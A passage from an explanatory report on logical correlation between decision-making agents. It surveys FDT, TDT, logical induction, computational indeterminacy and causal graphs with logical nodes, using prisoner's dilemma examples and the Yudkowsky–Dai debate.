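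If A cooperates, n is probably prime, so B probably cooperates too, even though neither program contains the other or computes the ideal rule exactly. Yudkowsky's slightly unreliable calculators are correlated in the same way, and one can use a graph that includes the ideal answer to calculate the correlation from their error rates. People trying to work out the rational choice might also be correlated this way, if there is one right answer and they are fairly good at finding it.

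The loosest connection is a similar design or training history. Suppose each agent stores some past games and copies the act from the game whose stakes were closest to the present ones. A remembers cooperating for $10 and defecting for $100. B remembers cooperating for $12 and defecting for $90. A therefore switches to defecting at $55, and B at $51. They have no stored game in common, but among whole-dollar stakes they clearly differ only at $52, $53 and $54. With millions of examples and a more complicated way of generalising, it might be impossible to find such gaps without running both programs.

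As with programmers who attended the same school, the correlation is logical only if it remains after a reasoner has read both programs' source code. It may well remain here, because such programs can be so complicated that she can't work out what they will do.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) doubts that FDT can handle agents with different source code, such as you and your brother, or the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The post argues that there is no answer to whether changing your algorithm would change the other agent's, because the answer would depend on how one mathematical function would behave in an impossible world where a different function behaved differently. It accepts that you can have a degree of confidence that your twin will cooperate if you do. That is enough for someone who reasons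 only from correlations in her beliefs, although her estimate for successive versions of a language model may be little more than a guess.

### Opposite outputs

Agents can be correlated without acting alike, as the copy of A with its two acts swapped shows. *Logical Correlation* compares a similar program, which flips every bit of an agent's output, with one that produces the same output as the agent in a completely different way. Intuitively, the agent has far more control over the program that flips her output. But the post's formula gives that program the worse score, because differences between outputs outweigh everything else.

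A commenter on the post asks why logical correlation should be a distance, since ordinary correlation can be positive, negative or neutral. This is a good objection, because a distance only measures how close two programs are and cannot distinguish an output that is always the opposite of A's from one that is unrelated to A's. The difference matters in Dai's game where two copies each win $10 only if they pick different options, since an agent whose partner reverses her choice wins every time.

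### What no general method can decide

No program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone has a perfect equivalence checker and wants to know whether a program `m` stops. She writes the following.

```
def disguised(n):
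    m()
    return agent_a(n)
```

`disguised` returns whatever `agent_a` returns if `m` stops, and never returns if `m` runs forever. The two therefore compute the same function exactly when `m` stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given `m` stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, whether the function a program computes has a given property, such as always returning "cooperate" or always matching `agent_a`. The only exceptions are properties that every computable function has or that none has. Agents therefore have no universal test for whether a stranger's program is equivalent to their own.

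They can still use proofs to determine whether particular pairs of programs return the same outputs. For `add_up` and `shortcut`, the proof is by induction. Both return 1 when n is 1. If both return k(k + 1)/2 when n is k, then `add_up` returns k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) when n is k + 1. This equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is what `shortcut` returns. The programs therefore agree for every positive integer n, and the proof doesn't require running either one.

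An agent can also prove that two programs' outputs match when she can't compute them. Contributors to the forum discussed an example with two functions, f and g, that agent A is too weak to evaluate. A cooperates if f() + g() is even, and B cooperates if g() + f() is even. A can still prove that the outputs match, because the order of addition makes no difference. She then knows that she and B will do the same thing, but not what it will be.

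Rice's theorem also matters less when the agents have deadlines. If both programs must answer within a minute and can receive only finitely many inputs, someone could in principle run them on every input and compare the results. The obstacle is then computing time, which a real agent usually runs out of long before reaching an undecidable question.

### Yudkowsky and Dai on hidden code

In 2009, Yudkowsky and Dai argued about whether agents can be logically correlated if neither can inspect the other's code. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagined that Omega asks two skilled people to design one AI each. The AIs face some problems alone and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other, without seeing each other's source code. Dai thought each designer would want her AI to defect, because the designers' minds are not logically related.

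Yudkowsky answered that Dai was contradicting himself. Dai had applied one argument to both designers and concluded that both would choose defection, so he was already treating their decisions as closely connected. Yudkowsky thought Dai was assuming that logical dependence could come only from examining the other agent's code in detail. Yudkowsky held that anyone who confidently predicts that the other player will defect is already guessing at that player's code.

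Dai replied that if nobody smokes and nobody gets cancer, smoking and cancer are not correlated. A correlation between players requires some chance that both cooperate and some chance that both defect. Dai is right on the definition used here, because a reasoner who is certain that both players will defect has no correlation between their choices in her beliefs. Yudkowsky needs the further claim that if one player's reasoning had led her to cooperate, the other's would have too. Mutual defection is weak support for this claim, since the players might defect for reasons that would lead them to choose differently from each other in a slightly different case.

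Dai also asked what evidence one AI could have about another's code if the other could fake it almost perfectly. An AI that follows TDT and meets an alien AI would have to estimate how many AI builders in the universe follow TDT themselves. Dai thought few did, because evolution seemed unlikely to produce such builders. Yudkowsky accepted that if agents start out highly uncorrelated, the rare ones that follow TDT should defect. The two therefore agreed about what to do at each level of correlation, and Yudkowsky later suggested that their main remaining difference might be over how much correlation there is before anyone reads any code.

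Dai's most puzzling example involved three agents who are identical except in their beliefs, two of whom play each other. A and B each believe that they are perfectly correlated with each other but not at all with C, and C believes that it is correlated with neither. With this report's payoffs, A expects 1 from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating, since half the time it will meet B and get 3. B reasons in the same way, so both cooperate and C defects. Each agent's belief turns out to be accurate, partly because the agents acted on it. Yudkowsky doubted that C would reason like this if it saw that reasoning differently might lead to mutual cooperation. He expected rational agents who start from mutual defection to look for ways to become more correlated.

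Dai could see two ways for agents with different source code to become correlated. They might converge on a decision theory that seems obvious to all of them, or each might deliberately make its move conditional on the other's. He thought neither was very powerful compared with being able to prove what one's source code is.

Agents that converge on the same decision theory might still make different choices, because they can have different heuristics, intuitions, prior beliefs and goals. An agent may also have an incentive to avoid joining a large group of correlated agents. Yudkowsky replied that these differences matter only if they lead some players to cooperate and others to defect, and Dai himself expected everyone to defect.

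Conditional moves are difficult when neither agent knows the other's code. An agent has to choose which of many possible opponents to condition on, and her opponent cannot know that she has done so. The two may also want different things from the correlation. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no player wants her opponent to be able to match his move to hers. Yudkowsky called Dai's worries basically reasonable and agreed that matters would be much simpler if superintelligent AIs could easily show each other their code. The exchange gives good reason to think agents can be correlated without reading each other's code, but no way to estimate how much.

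### Which function a physical system computes

All of these cases assume that each agent runs a definite program. MacAskill denies that physics settles which program that is. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that its minus signs are reversed, so it shows −4 where the ordinary one shows 4, and vice versa. The two run different algorithms if the foreign minus sign marks negative numbers, but the same algorithm in different notation if it marks positive ones. MacAskill holds that there is no deeper fact about whether the algorithms are the same. He infers that even a predictor who simulates the agent runs the agent's algorithm under some interpretations but not others, so FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

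Philosophers of computing have long discussed a similar problem, called computational indeterminacy. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) illustrates it with an electronic gate that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the meanings are swapped, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1.

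Other cases do not depend on swapping labels. Fresco and his co-authors discuss the philosopher Oron Shagrir's example of a circuit with low, medium and high voltages. To use it as a two-valued device, an engineer has to group medium with either high or low. In the table, the group that contains high counts as 1.

| Inputs | Output | Medium counts as 1 | Medium counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
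| low, medium | medium | 0, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| medium, high | medium | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The circuit computes OR if medium counts as 1 and AND if medium counts as 0, although nothing about the circuit has changed.

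According to one published reply to MacAskill, the foreign calculator computes the ordinary answer and then reverses the sign. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5, so both depend on the same sum even though their outputs differ. A critic asked why we shouldn't instead say that the ordinary calculator reverses the foreign one's answer. For this purpose, it doesn't matter which calculator we describe as reversing the other's answer, because each display determines the other.

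This reply seems enough to deal with the minus signs. If a predictor's simulation prints "two" whenever the agent takes one box, and the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the simulation prints "two", the agent has the same reason to take one box as before. The reply does not answer MacAskill's further worry that most accounts of computation let a physical process run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, an agent following FDT would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

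Philosophers have proposed several ways to limit the number of computations a device performs. Gualtiero Piccinini argues that relabelling a device's states changes nothing about how it works, and that a device usually performs the task that uses all its distinct inputs and outputs. Shagrir's circuit would then compute a function with three values. Fresco and colleagues object that real devices often do less than they could. A computer's arithmetic unit, for instance, usually has more inputs than any one job needs. Shagrir thinks that what a system's states represent determines what it computes. Fresco and colleagues appeal instead to what the system is for, which may depend on its surroundings, and claim that nothing computes outside such a context.

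On this last view, the economy is not running the agent's algorithm, because that is not its function. But the view may exclude too much. An atom-for-atom duplicate of the agent that formed by chance would have no designer and no evolutionary history. If functions come only from design or natural selection, the duplicate's brain would have no function and would compute nothing. Yet it would still do what the agent does in the same situation, and she would be unwise to ignore that.

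A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* proposes a different test. Two systems run the same algorithm, for the purpose of making a decision, if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The commenter admits that the test fails for calculations so easy that nobody needs a hint, but it works for an agent who is still deliberating, because she does not yet know her own output. In the commenter's example, an agent in a red room plays against a twin in a blue room. Her program is in C, and the twin's is in a language that differs from C only in swapping capital and small letters. The agent can reason that if her program cooperates in her situation, it would also cooperate in the twin's, because swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the computation gives another valid computation. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does,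 so the twin cooperates too. By the same argument, if she defects, her twin defects.

This test also helps with the case of the economy. To match the economy's states to the steps of the agent's algorithm, someone would probably have to run the algorithm first and then choose matches that fit. The matching could not help the agent predict the economy, because making it requires the answer she is looking for. But the commenter's example assumes that the twin runs a program in a known language, and MacAskill asked what makes that true.

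Defenders of FDT also reply that other theories share the problem. One points out that anyone who thinks suffering depends on which computations a brain performs already needs there to be a fact about which ones it performs. This gives people who hold that view a reason to hope for a solution, but it does not provide one, and it will not persuade someone who rejects that view of the mind.

A reasoner who works with correlation in beliefs may not need a fact about which function or algorithm a machine implements. She can identify logical correlation by asking, as with the calculators on Mars and Venus, whether one machine's behavior would still be evidence about the other's if she knew the full physical state of both. This question doesn't involve functions or algorithms, so it doesn't matter whether she reads a minus sign as negative or positive. But to answer it, she has to imagine knowing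 far more physical facts than she does, while having drawn hardly any conclusions from them, and say what she would then believe.

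## Modelling the correlation as uncertainty about mathematics

### Why a perfect reasoner sees no correlation

The program `agent_a` cooperates on input 100 because the sum from 1 to 100 is even. This is a theorem, and ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of 1. This follows from the rule that a statement is never more probable than anything it implies. In logic, every statement implies every theorem, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that `agent_a` cooperates on input 100. Under this rule, anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain that `agent_a` cooperates on input 100, even if she has never run the program.

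In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) also contrast uncertainty about the 87,653rd digit of π with uncertainty about an unseen coin. Thought alone can't reveal how the coin landed, but someone unsure of the digit could calculate it without observing anything new.

A reasoner who obeys the rule and knows the source code and inputs of two deterministic agents must therefore be certain of both their acts, so the acts are not correlated for her. She also can't apply EDT, because for each agent she assigns probability 0 to one of the two possible acts.

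One repair is to let her break the rule until she has proved the relevant implication. Philosophers have proposed versions of this since the 1960s. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what probability she should assign before she finds the proof. The programs can be correlated for her only during that period.

A standard argument for the rules of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. This requirement is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker can do the same to anyone who doesn't know a theorem that the bookmaker knows. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but limit the bookmaker's computing power.

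### Prices for mathematical sentences

The theory of logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence of a formal language, such as "this program returns 'cooperate' on input 100", has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 0.75 that day. She has to buy and sell at the prices she posts, and she revises them daily.

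Meanwhile, a slow process adds theorems to a list. By day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of basic arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can consult the list, but she also tries to put high prices on theorems long before the process proves them.

Traders look for mistakes in her prices. A trader is a rule that produces a set of orders for each day, which may depend on all the prices so far. For instance, buying three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and selling two shares of another at 30 cents costs a net 60 cents. A trader is efficient if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this particular limit on computing time is not crucial.

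A trader's orders must also change gradually as prices change. Otherwise, traders could exploit any price for a sentence that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents". Below 50 cents the sentence is true, so they would buy, and at 50 cents or more it is false, so they would sell. If a trader's orders change gradually, there is some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

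A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such labellings, its losses stay within some fixed limit while its gains have no limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader might appear to lose 50 cents a share until the theorem is listed, but from then on each new share brings a certain profit of 50 cents. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If the list shows that at least one of two sentences is true, ten shares of each, bought at 20 and 30 cents, cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

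The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can generate prices that meet this criterion. For any single trader, one can find prices at which that trader chooses not to trade. Their program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and finds such prices for the combined trader.

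### Two families of programs that always match

Suppose there are two sequences of programs, a₁, a₂, a₃, … and b₁, b₂, b₃, …, and each program returns "cooperate" or "defect". The code for the nth pair is easy to write down, but its running time grows enormously with n. The two outputs have matched in every pair anyone has run. In fact they match for every n, though nobody has a general proof.

For each n, the sentence "aₙ and bₙ return the same act" is a theorem, because running both programs proves it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling back to 80 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for both programs to finish, collect $1 and start again. It would never risk more than 80 cents, and its profits would grow without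 limit, which the criterion forbids. So the reasoner comes to expect a match in the next pair long before she could run it.

She may still have no idea which act the next pair will return. Suppose the a-programs cooperate half the time, and no efficient method can pick out the cases in which they do. The price of "aₙ cooperates" then approaches 50 cents. So does the price of "aₙ and bₙ both cooperate", because the two sentences are true in exactly the same cases. Mutual cooperation has probability of about 0.5, while the product of the separate probabilities is about 0.25. In the earlier notation, r is close to 1 and s close to 0, so the gap between them is far above the one-third that cooperation requires.

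The outputs need not always match. If they match in nine pairs out of ten, with no detectable pattern in the exceptions, the price of a match approaches 90 cents. If each program also cooperates half the time, r approaches 0.9 and s approaches 0.1. In the earlier example of two agents whose acts depend on the same digit of π, the price of mutual cooperation approaches 30 cents, provided that late digits are as hard to predict as they seem. The earlier calculation gave the same figure by assuming that all ten digits were equally likely.

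These results hold only in the long run, and the theory puts no useful limit on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still meet the criterion if its beliefs were ruined on day 23 by setting every price to zero. The criterion therefore doesn't determine what an agent should believe about a particular opponent on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also regard the algorithm as impractical, and it has no way of deciding which questions should get computing time.

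A reasoner's record can also mislead when many sentences depend on the same fact. In one of their examples, the parity of one very late digit of π determines whether the first sentence on a list is true, another digit determines the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. Someone who can't predict the digits should assign every sentence a probability of 50%. Yet a billion sentences in a row may turn out true, which makes her look badly calibrated. Similarly, an agent who has played a thousand copies of one opponent has evidence about only one program.

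### Conditionals that nobody tests

In both families, the reasoner is an outside observer. An agent choosing her own act needs r, the probability that her opponent cooperates if she cooperates, and s, the probability that her opponent cooperates if she defects. A contributor to the forum argues that r and s are never both tested mathematically, so two agents could disagree for ever about how correlated they are.

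Alice's program returns only one act. If it returns "defect", Bob's act tests s. It was mathematically impossible all along for Alice to cooperate, so nothing tests r, and anyone who bet on what Bob would do if she cooperated gets their stake back.

Alice can't find the right value of r in some other way either. One could in principle calculate what would have happened under different laws of physics, but when the supposition is itself mathematical, the rules of calculation are also in doubt. For example, would Fermat's last theorem be true if the second digit of π were a 9? Someone who has seen a proof that a 9 there would refute the theorem will answer no, while someone who hasn't may fall back on 50 per cent. The answer depends on how much mathematics one holds fixed, and the contributor sees no particular amount as the correct one.

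Alice's estimate of r must therefore come from heuristics that she developed by predicting mathematics she could check. Pressure to predict well pushes different agents towards the same beliefs about checkable facts, but much less strongly towards heuristics that give the same answers to questions nobody can check. So two agents can agree on all settled mathematics and still disagree about r.

Suppose two advisers both tell Alice that s is 0.1, but the pessimist puts r at 0.2 and the optimist puts it at 0.9. Both value defecting at 1.3, but the pessimist values cooperating at 0.6 and the optimist values it at 2.7. Alice follows the pessimist's advice and defects, and Bob defects too. Both advisers gave Bob a 90 per cent chance of defecting if she did, so she has no reason to switch to the optimist, whose advice might have led to mutual cooperation.

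Logical induction does not remove the difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on an extra sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. But if the sentence says that Alice's program returns an act it does not in fact return, the enlarged theory contradicts itself. Once the contradiction appears on the list of theorems, no labelling of sentences as true or false fits the list, so a trader's holdings cannot be valued. No trader then counts as exploiting the market, and the logical induction criterion allows any prices.

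The best reply is that Alice doesn't know beforehand which conditional will be tested, so she has to use the same heuristics for both. If those heuristics have done well on thousands of tested conditionals, she has some reason to trust them on an untested one. The contributor accepts this reply, and it considerably weakens the argument. The reply works less well for conditions that almost never come true. For example, an agent who defects against every stranger learns nothing about how strangers act when she cooperates.

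The contributor illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who can read each other's source code but can't easily work out what the other will do. Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will encourage cooperation. She drops the idea because her heuristics pick out features of Bob's code that suggest he would respond badly. Bob, using his own heuristics, had predicted that he would reciprocate. They fail to cooperate, and because Alice never made the commitment, neither prediction is proved wrong. They could repeat this failure indefinitely. According to the contributor, logical inductors with unlucky starting assumptions can get stuck in the same way forever, even as their beliefs about settled mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

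Alice and Bob could try to solve this by talking. If Alice announces, "If you say 'coconut', I will cooperate," Bob learns that her program prints this sentence. But he still has to judge what it will do if he says "coconut" and what it will do if he says "banana", and with his heuristics he may interpret the announcement differently than she does with hers. They could instead pool their heuristics by letting the traders from both their markets compete in a single market. This takes much more computing, and the extra computation might reveal the action they are trying to predict, which would end the correlation.

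Alice and Bob could also rewrite themselves to cooperate if they find a suitable proof about each other. This method relies on Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Alice first has to judge whether rewriting herself would lead Bob to cooperate, which is another conditional that may go untested. Any part of her that still runs on heuristics might also interfere with the part that runs on proofs.

The remaining proposal is for Alice to act at random once in a while. If she cooperates by chance and Bob cooperates in response, she can correct her estimate of r. The contributor notes that random acts can lower her payoff, that she learns more slowly if she explores less often, and that a random defection could end cooperation that was going well.

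Exploration can also give the wrong answer when the correlation comes from shared reasoning. Suppose Alice and an exact copy of her both normally defect, but each rolls its own dice to cooperate at random in 1 per cent of games. In the games where Alice cooperates, her copy still defects 99 per cent of the time, so she concludes that r is 0.01. But she wanted to know what her copy does when she cooperates because of her reasoning rather than a dice roll.

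The contributor is fairly optimistic that superintelligent AIs would develop similar enough heuristics, and guesses that there is a 20 per cent chance they would fail to coordinate because their heuristics differ too much, assuming that coordination is all they want. The argument's premises are hard to deny, but how much they matter depends on how closely heuristics converge when they all succeed on checkable mathematics, and the argument gives no way to measure this.

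### Beliefs that make themselves true

If mathematics doesn't settle what two agents should believe about their correlation, their beliefs may help settle the question. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, whenever both agents believe it, they reach decisions that make it true. The table applies this to the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs.

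| What both agents believe | Payoffs each considers possible | What each does | Is the belief true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will act alike | 3 for cooperating, 1 for defecting | Cooperates | Yes |
| We will act differently | 0 for cooperating, 4 for defecting | Defects | No |
| Each of us will choose as if our decisions were independent | All four | Defects | Yes |

The last row is Armstrong's description of CDT. Two of the three beliefs are therefore self-confirming, but one leads to mutual cooperation and the other to mutual defection. The beliefs in Dai's example of three otherwise identical agents were self-confirming in much the same way.

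Exact copies will act alike whatever they believe, but a linking between strangers works more like an agreement, in that both must believe in it. If A believes that they will act alike while B treats their decisions as independent, A cooperates, B defects, and A gets nothing. Under Armstrong's theory, an agent should adopt a self-confirming linking with any other agent who would do the same, so she needs some evidence that the other agent would.

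The agents don't have to be identical. In Armstrong's example, one agent wakes up if a fair coin lands heads and two wake up if it lands tails, and none of them can tell which happened. Each may buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and they want money only for a shared cause. If they all buy at a price of x pounds, the cause gains an expected 1 − 3x/2 pounds, so they should buy at any price below £2/3.

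Now suppose that each agent also has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more, perhaps because she likes its color. The two agents who wake on tails can still safely believe that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3, where both will buy, or more than 5 pence above £2/3, where both will refuse. At prices in between, this belief is no longer safe, because an agent who likes the color might buy while the other refuses.

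Agents often have several self-confirming linkings available. Some may be better for everyone than the CDT linking, but the agents can disagree about which to adopt. For example, those who like the coupon's color may prefer a different linking from those who don't. The agents then have to negotiate, and Armstrong leaves out both this negotiation and linkings that are only probable. Two agents who follow his theory may also decide differently if one is selfish and the other altruistic, even if both believe that they will decide alike.

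### When one player can compute the other's move

The correlation also depends on how much each player can compute. In Wei Dai's game, a slow player A and a fast player B are imperfectly correlated at first. B runs A's program to the end and learns her move. That certainty removes the correlation, so defecting raises B's payoff by 1 whatever A's move is.

A cannot run B's program, but she can work out that any player who is certain of her move and compares payoffs like this will defect. She therefore expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she defects, and each player gets 1. If B had been as slow as A, and each had given the other a 90 per cent chance of matching, both would have cooperated and received 3, so B's extra computing power leaves each player 2 worse off.

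A commenter objected that A's move might depend on B's, in which case B's simulation would not produce a definite answer. Dai replied that A has limited time and must eventually return something, so B can keep simulating her until she does. The commenter also asked why B would run a simulation that leads to mutual defection. In Dai's 2009 theory, B does not choose whether to simulate, because the "mathematical intuition subroutine" determines which calculations happen and the agent does not choose how that subroutine works. A general ban on simulation would be no better, since a player who can simulate her opponent in rock-paper-scissors wins every time.

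The updateless reply is that B should follow the policy she would have chosen before learning A's move. If B's policy is always to defect, A will defect and B will get 1. If B's policy is to copy A's move, A gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A will cooperate and B will get 3. Copying is better for B, as long as A can foresee B's policy.

Updatelessness works well if B watches A move, because an updateless agent sets aside what she observes. But if B simulates A, she learns a mathematical fact. To be updateless about that too, she has to ignore some of her mathematical knowledge, and it is hard to say which parts. If she ignores all of it, she can't compare the payoffs of different policies. If she ignores only the last step of the simulation, she may still be able to infer A's move from the earlier steps.

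With logical induction, B could draw the line by using the prices from an earlier day. In the two families of programs, the prices eventually reflect each match long before anyone could finish running the pair. On a day within that interval, B would know about the correlation but not A's move. However, no theorem identifies such a day for a given pair of programs. If B picks too early a day, the prices may be useless. There may also be no suitable day, if B can learn good heuristics for judging the correlation only from experience that also reveals A's move.

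### Agents that predict themselves and others together

More recently, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, modelled agents that learn about themselves and other agents at the same time. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats its own choices as separate from the world it predicts. The paper's agents instead have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what others will do. Such an agent reasons much as EDT recommends, and cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma.

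Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between agents by mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one thing from another. For the acts in the earlier table, with its probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, it is about 0.28 bits. For twins who are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, it is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if one twin always does the opposite of the other, so an agent can't decide whether to cooperate from mutual information alone.

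They also prove that an agent who gives simpler universes more weight will always start out with some mutual information between her policy and her surroundings. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight. Yudkowsky and Dai disagree about how much correlation exists before anyone reads any code, and this result supports the view that there is some, though it may still be far too little to make cooperation worthwhile.

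For these agents to learn to predict one another accurately, the true universe must be among the hypotheses they consider, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains other agents who are predicting them. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device.

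When the condition holds, they prove that the agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to her own beliefs, including her beliefs about how similar the others are to her. In a full embedded equilibrium, the policies are best given the true similarities. The proof covers only the subjective kind, so it does not seem to rule out the problem of untested conditionals. An agent who wrongly expects others to defect if she cooperates may never cooperate, and so never discover that she is wrong.

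This framework also differs from logical induction in what the uncertainty is about. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues are uncertain which universe they inhabit, and therefore which programs they and the others are running, whereas a logical inductor can be given two fully specified programs and be uncertain only about what they return. Two AIs built from the same base model count as similar in this framework, but their correlation might not pass the earlier test for logical correlation.

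## Modelling the correlation as a graph that includes logical facts

A graph can show why two agents will probably act alike, while a table of probabilities can record only that they will. In a causal graph, each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow runs from each cause, or parent, to its direct effects. The modeller also states how likely each value of a node is, given the values of its parents. These numbers determine the probability of every combination of values.

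### Conditioning and intervening

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) uses the example of a parasite to show why an agent needs the arrows as well as the probabilities. Suppose that *Toxoplasma gondii* makes people ill and also makes them adore cats. Arrows run from infection to illness and from infection to adoring cats, but no arrow joins the two effects. Suppose also that 20 per cent of people who adore cats fall ill, against 10 per cent of everyone else. The agent assigns a utility of −100 to illness and 1 to the pleasure of adoring cats.

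An agent who conditions on adoring cats treats it as evidence that she has the parasite. She expects −19 if she adores them and −10 if she doesn't, so she avoids cats, although this doesn't protect her. An agent who intervenes uses an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x). She deletes every arrow into X, sets X to the value x and recalculates only the nodes downstream of X. This removes the arrow from infection to adoring cats, so her chance of illness is the same either way, and she adores cats and gains 1.

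EDT conditions on the agent's act, while CDT intervenes on the node for her physical act. The graph has no arrow from one twin's act to the other's, so CDT treats the other twin's act as fixed.

### Why physical causes are not enough

Altair also turns Yudkowsky's argument about calculators on different planets into a series of graphs. In this version, Mayan engineers build a multiplying machine from cords and pegs, while mapmakers in Song-dynasty China automate the abacus. Both groups enter 758,439 and 990,452. You have not done the multiplication, and you wonder whether the third digit of each machine's answer is odd or even.

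A graph with one node for each machine's output and no arrows makes the outputs independent. If you saw an odd digit on the Chinese machine, you would still give the Mayan machine a 50 per cent chance of showing an even digit, which is wrong.

Adding a node for each machine's physical state, and a common cause of both states, doesn't solve the problem. Once you inspect both machines and find that they multiply correctly, their states screen off the common cause, and the outputs become independent again. You also can't use a single node for both outputs, because one machine might have a fault in its carrying mechanism.

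TDT adds a logical node for the product, with an arrow to each output. The probabilities on this node represent your uncertainty about a multiplication you haven't done. Seeing one output changes your beliefs about the product, and therefore about the other output. If you distrust one machine, you can weaken the arrow to its output without changing the other arrow.

TDT then treats the output of the agent's own decision algorithm as another logical fact, with arrows from its node to every physical act that results from running that algorithm. The agent regards this node, rather than her physical act, as what she decides. Otherwise she proceeds as in CDT.

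### FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write the same idea as a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph, x for what she has observed and V for how much she values the outcome. E is the expected value, and argmaxₐ picks the act a that makes it largest. The "FDT(P, G, x)" inside the do operator is the name of the node in her graph for the output she is still working out.

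The graph therefore contains a node whose name refers to the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless, because an agent can include a node for her output without knowing its value. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene also shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

In the twin case, both acts lie downstream of this node, so setting it changes both, and the agent cooperates.

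An FDT agent's initial confidence about what she will do makes no difference, because the do operator overwrites it. FDT therefore avoids EDT's trouble with agents who are certain, or nearly certain, of their own acts. For example, an agent may be sure that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem, and so nearly sure that the opaque box is full. She can still consider what would happen if she took both, by imagining that her decision function had a different output, which would change the prediction and probably leave the opaque box empty.

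After an observation, a CDT agent conditions her whole model on what she saw, while an FDT agent changes the node she intervenes on. Once she has read a letter, for example, the FDT agent chooses the output of her function on the input "letter". She doesn't hold fixed the fact that the letter arrived, because its arrival may depend on that output.

### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no method for deriving the graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. For example, a researcher can give a drug to randomly chosen patients and see what changes, but nobody can alter the product of 758,439 and 990,452 to find out what depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares call deriving the graph perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

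Yudkowsky and Soares also lack an account of logical counterfactuals, the mathematically impossible suppositions that FDT requires. They would like an operator that revises an agent's probabilities to fit any mathematical sentence she supposes true. She could use it to work out, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they use the do operator, which needs only a graph with the arrows already drawn. But whoever draws the arrows from a logical node has to decide what else would be different if that node had another value. Drawing the graph therefore requires a solution to the problem of logical counterfactuals.

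Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that supposition or its opposite is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow class of suppositions, mostly about how others would have predicted her. These points are somewhat reassuring, but mathematicians don't yet know which supposition is contradictory, while an agent who has nearly worked out her own output does. She has to keep the contradiction from spreading through the rest of her beliefs.

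Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes avoiding impossible suppositions. On this view, a logical counterfactual describes a change to someone's model rather than directly describing the world. The agent erases information about her decision until more than one choice fits what remains, and then compares the consistent possibilities.

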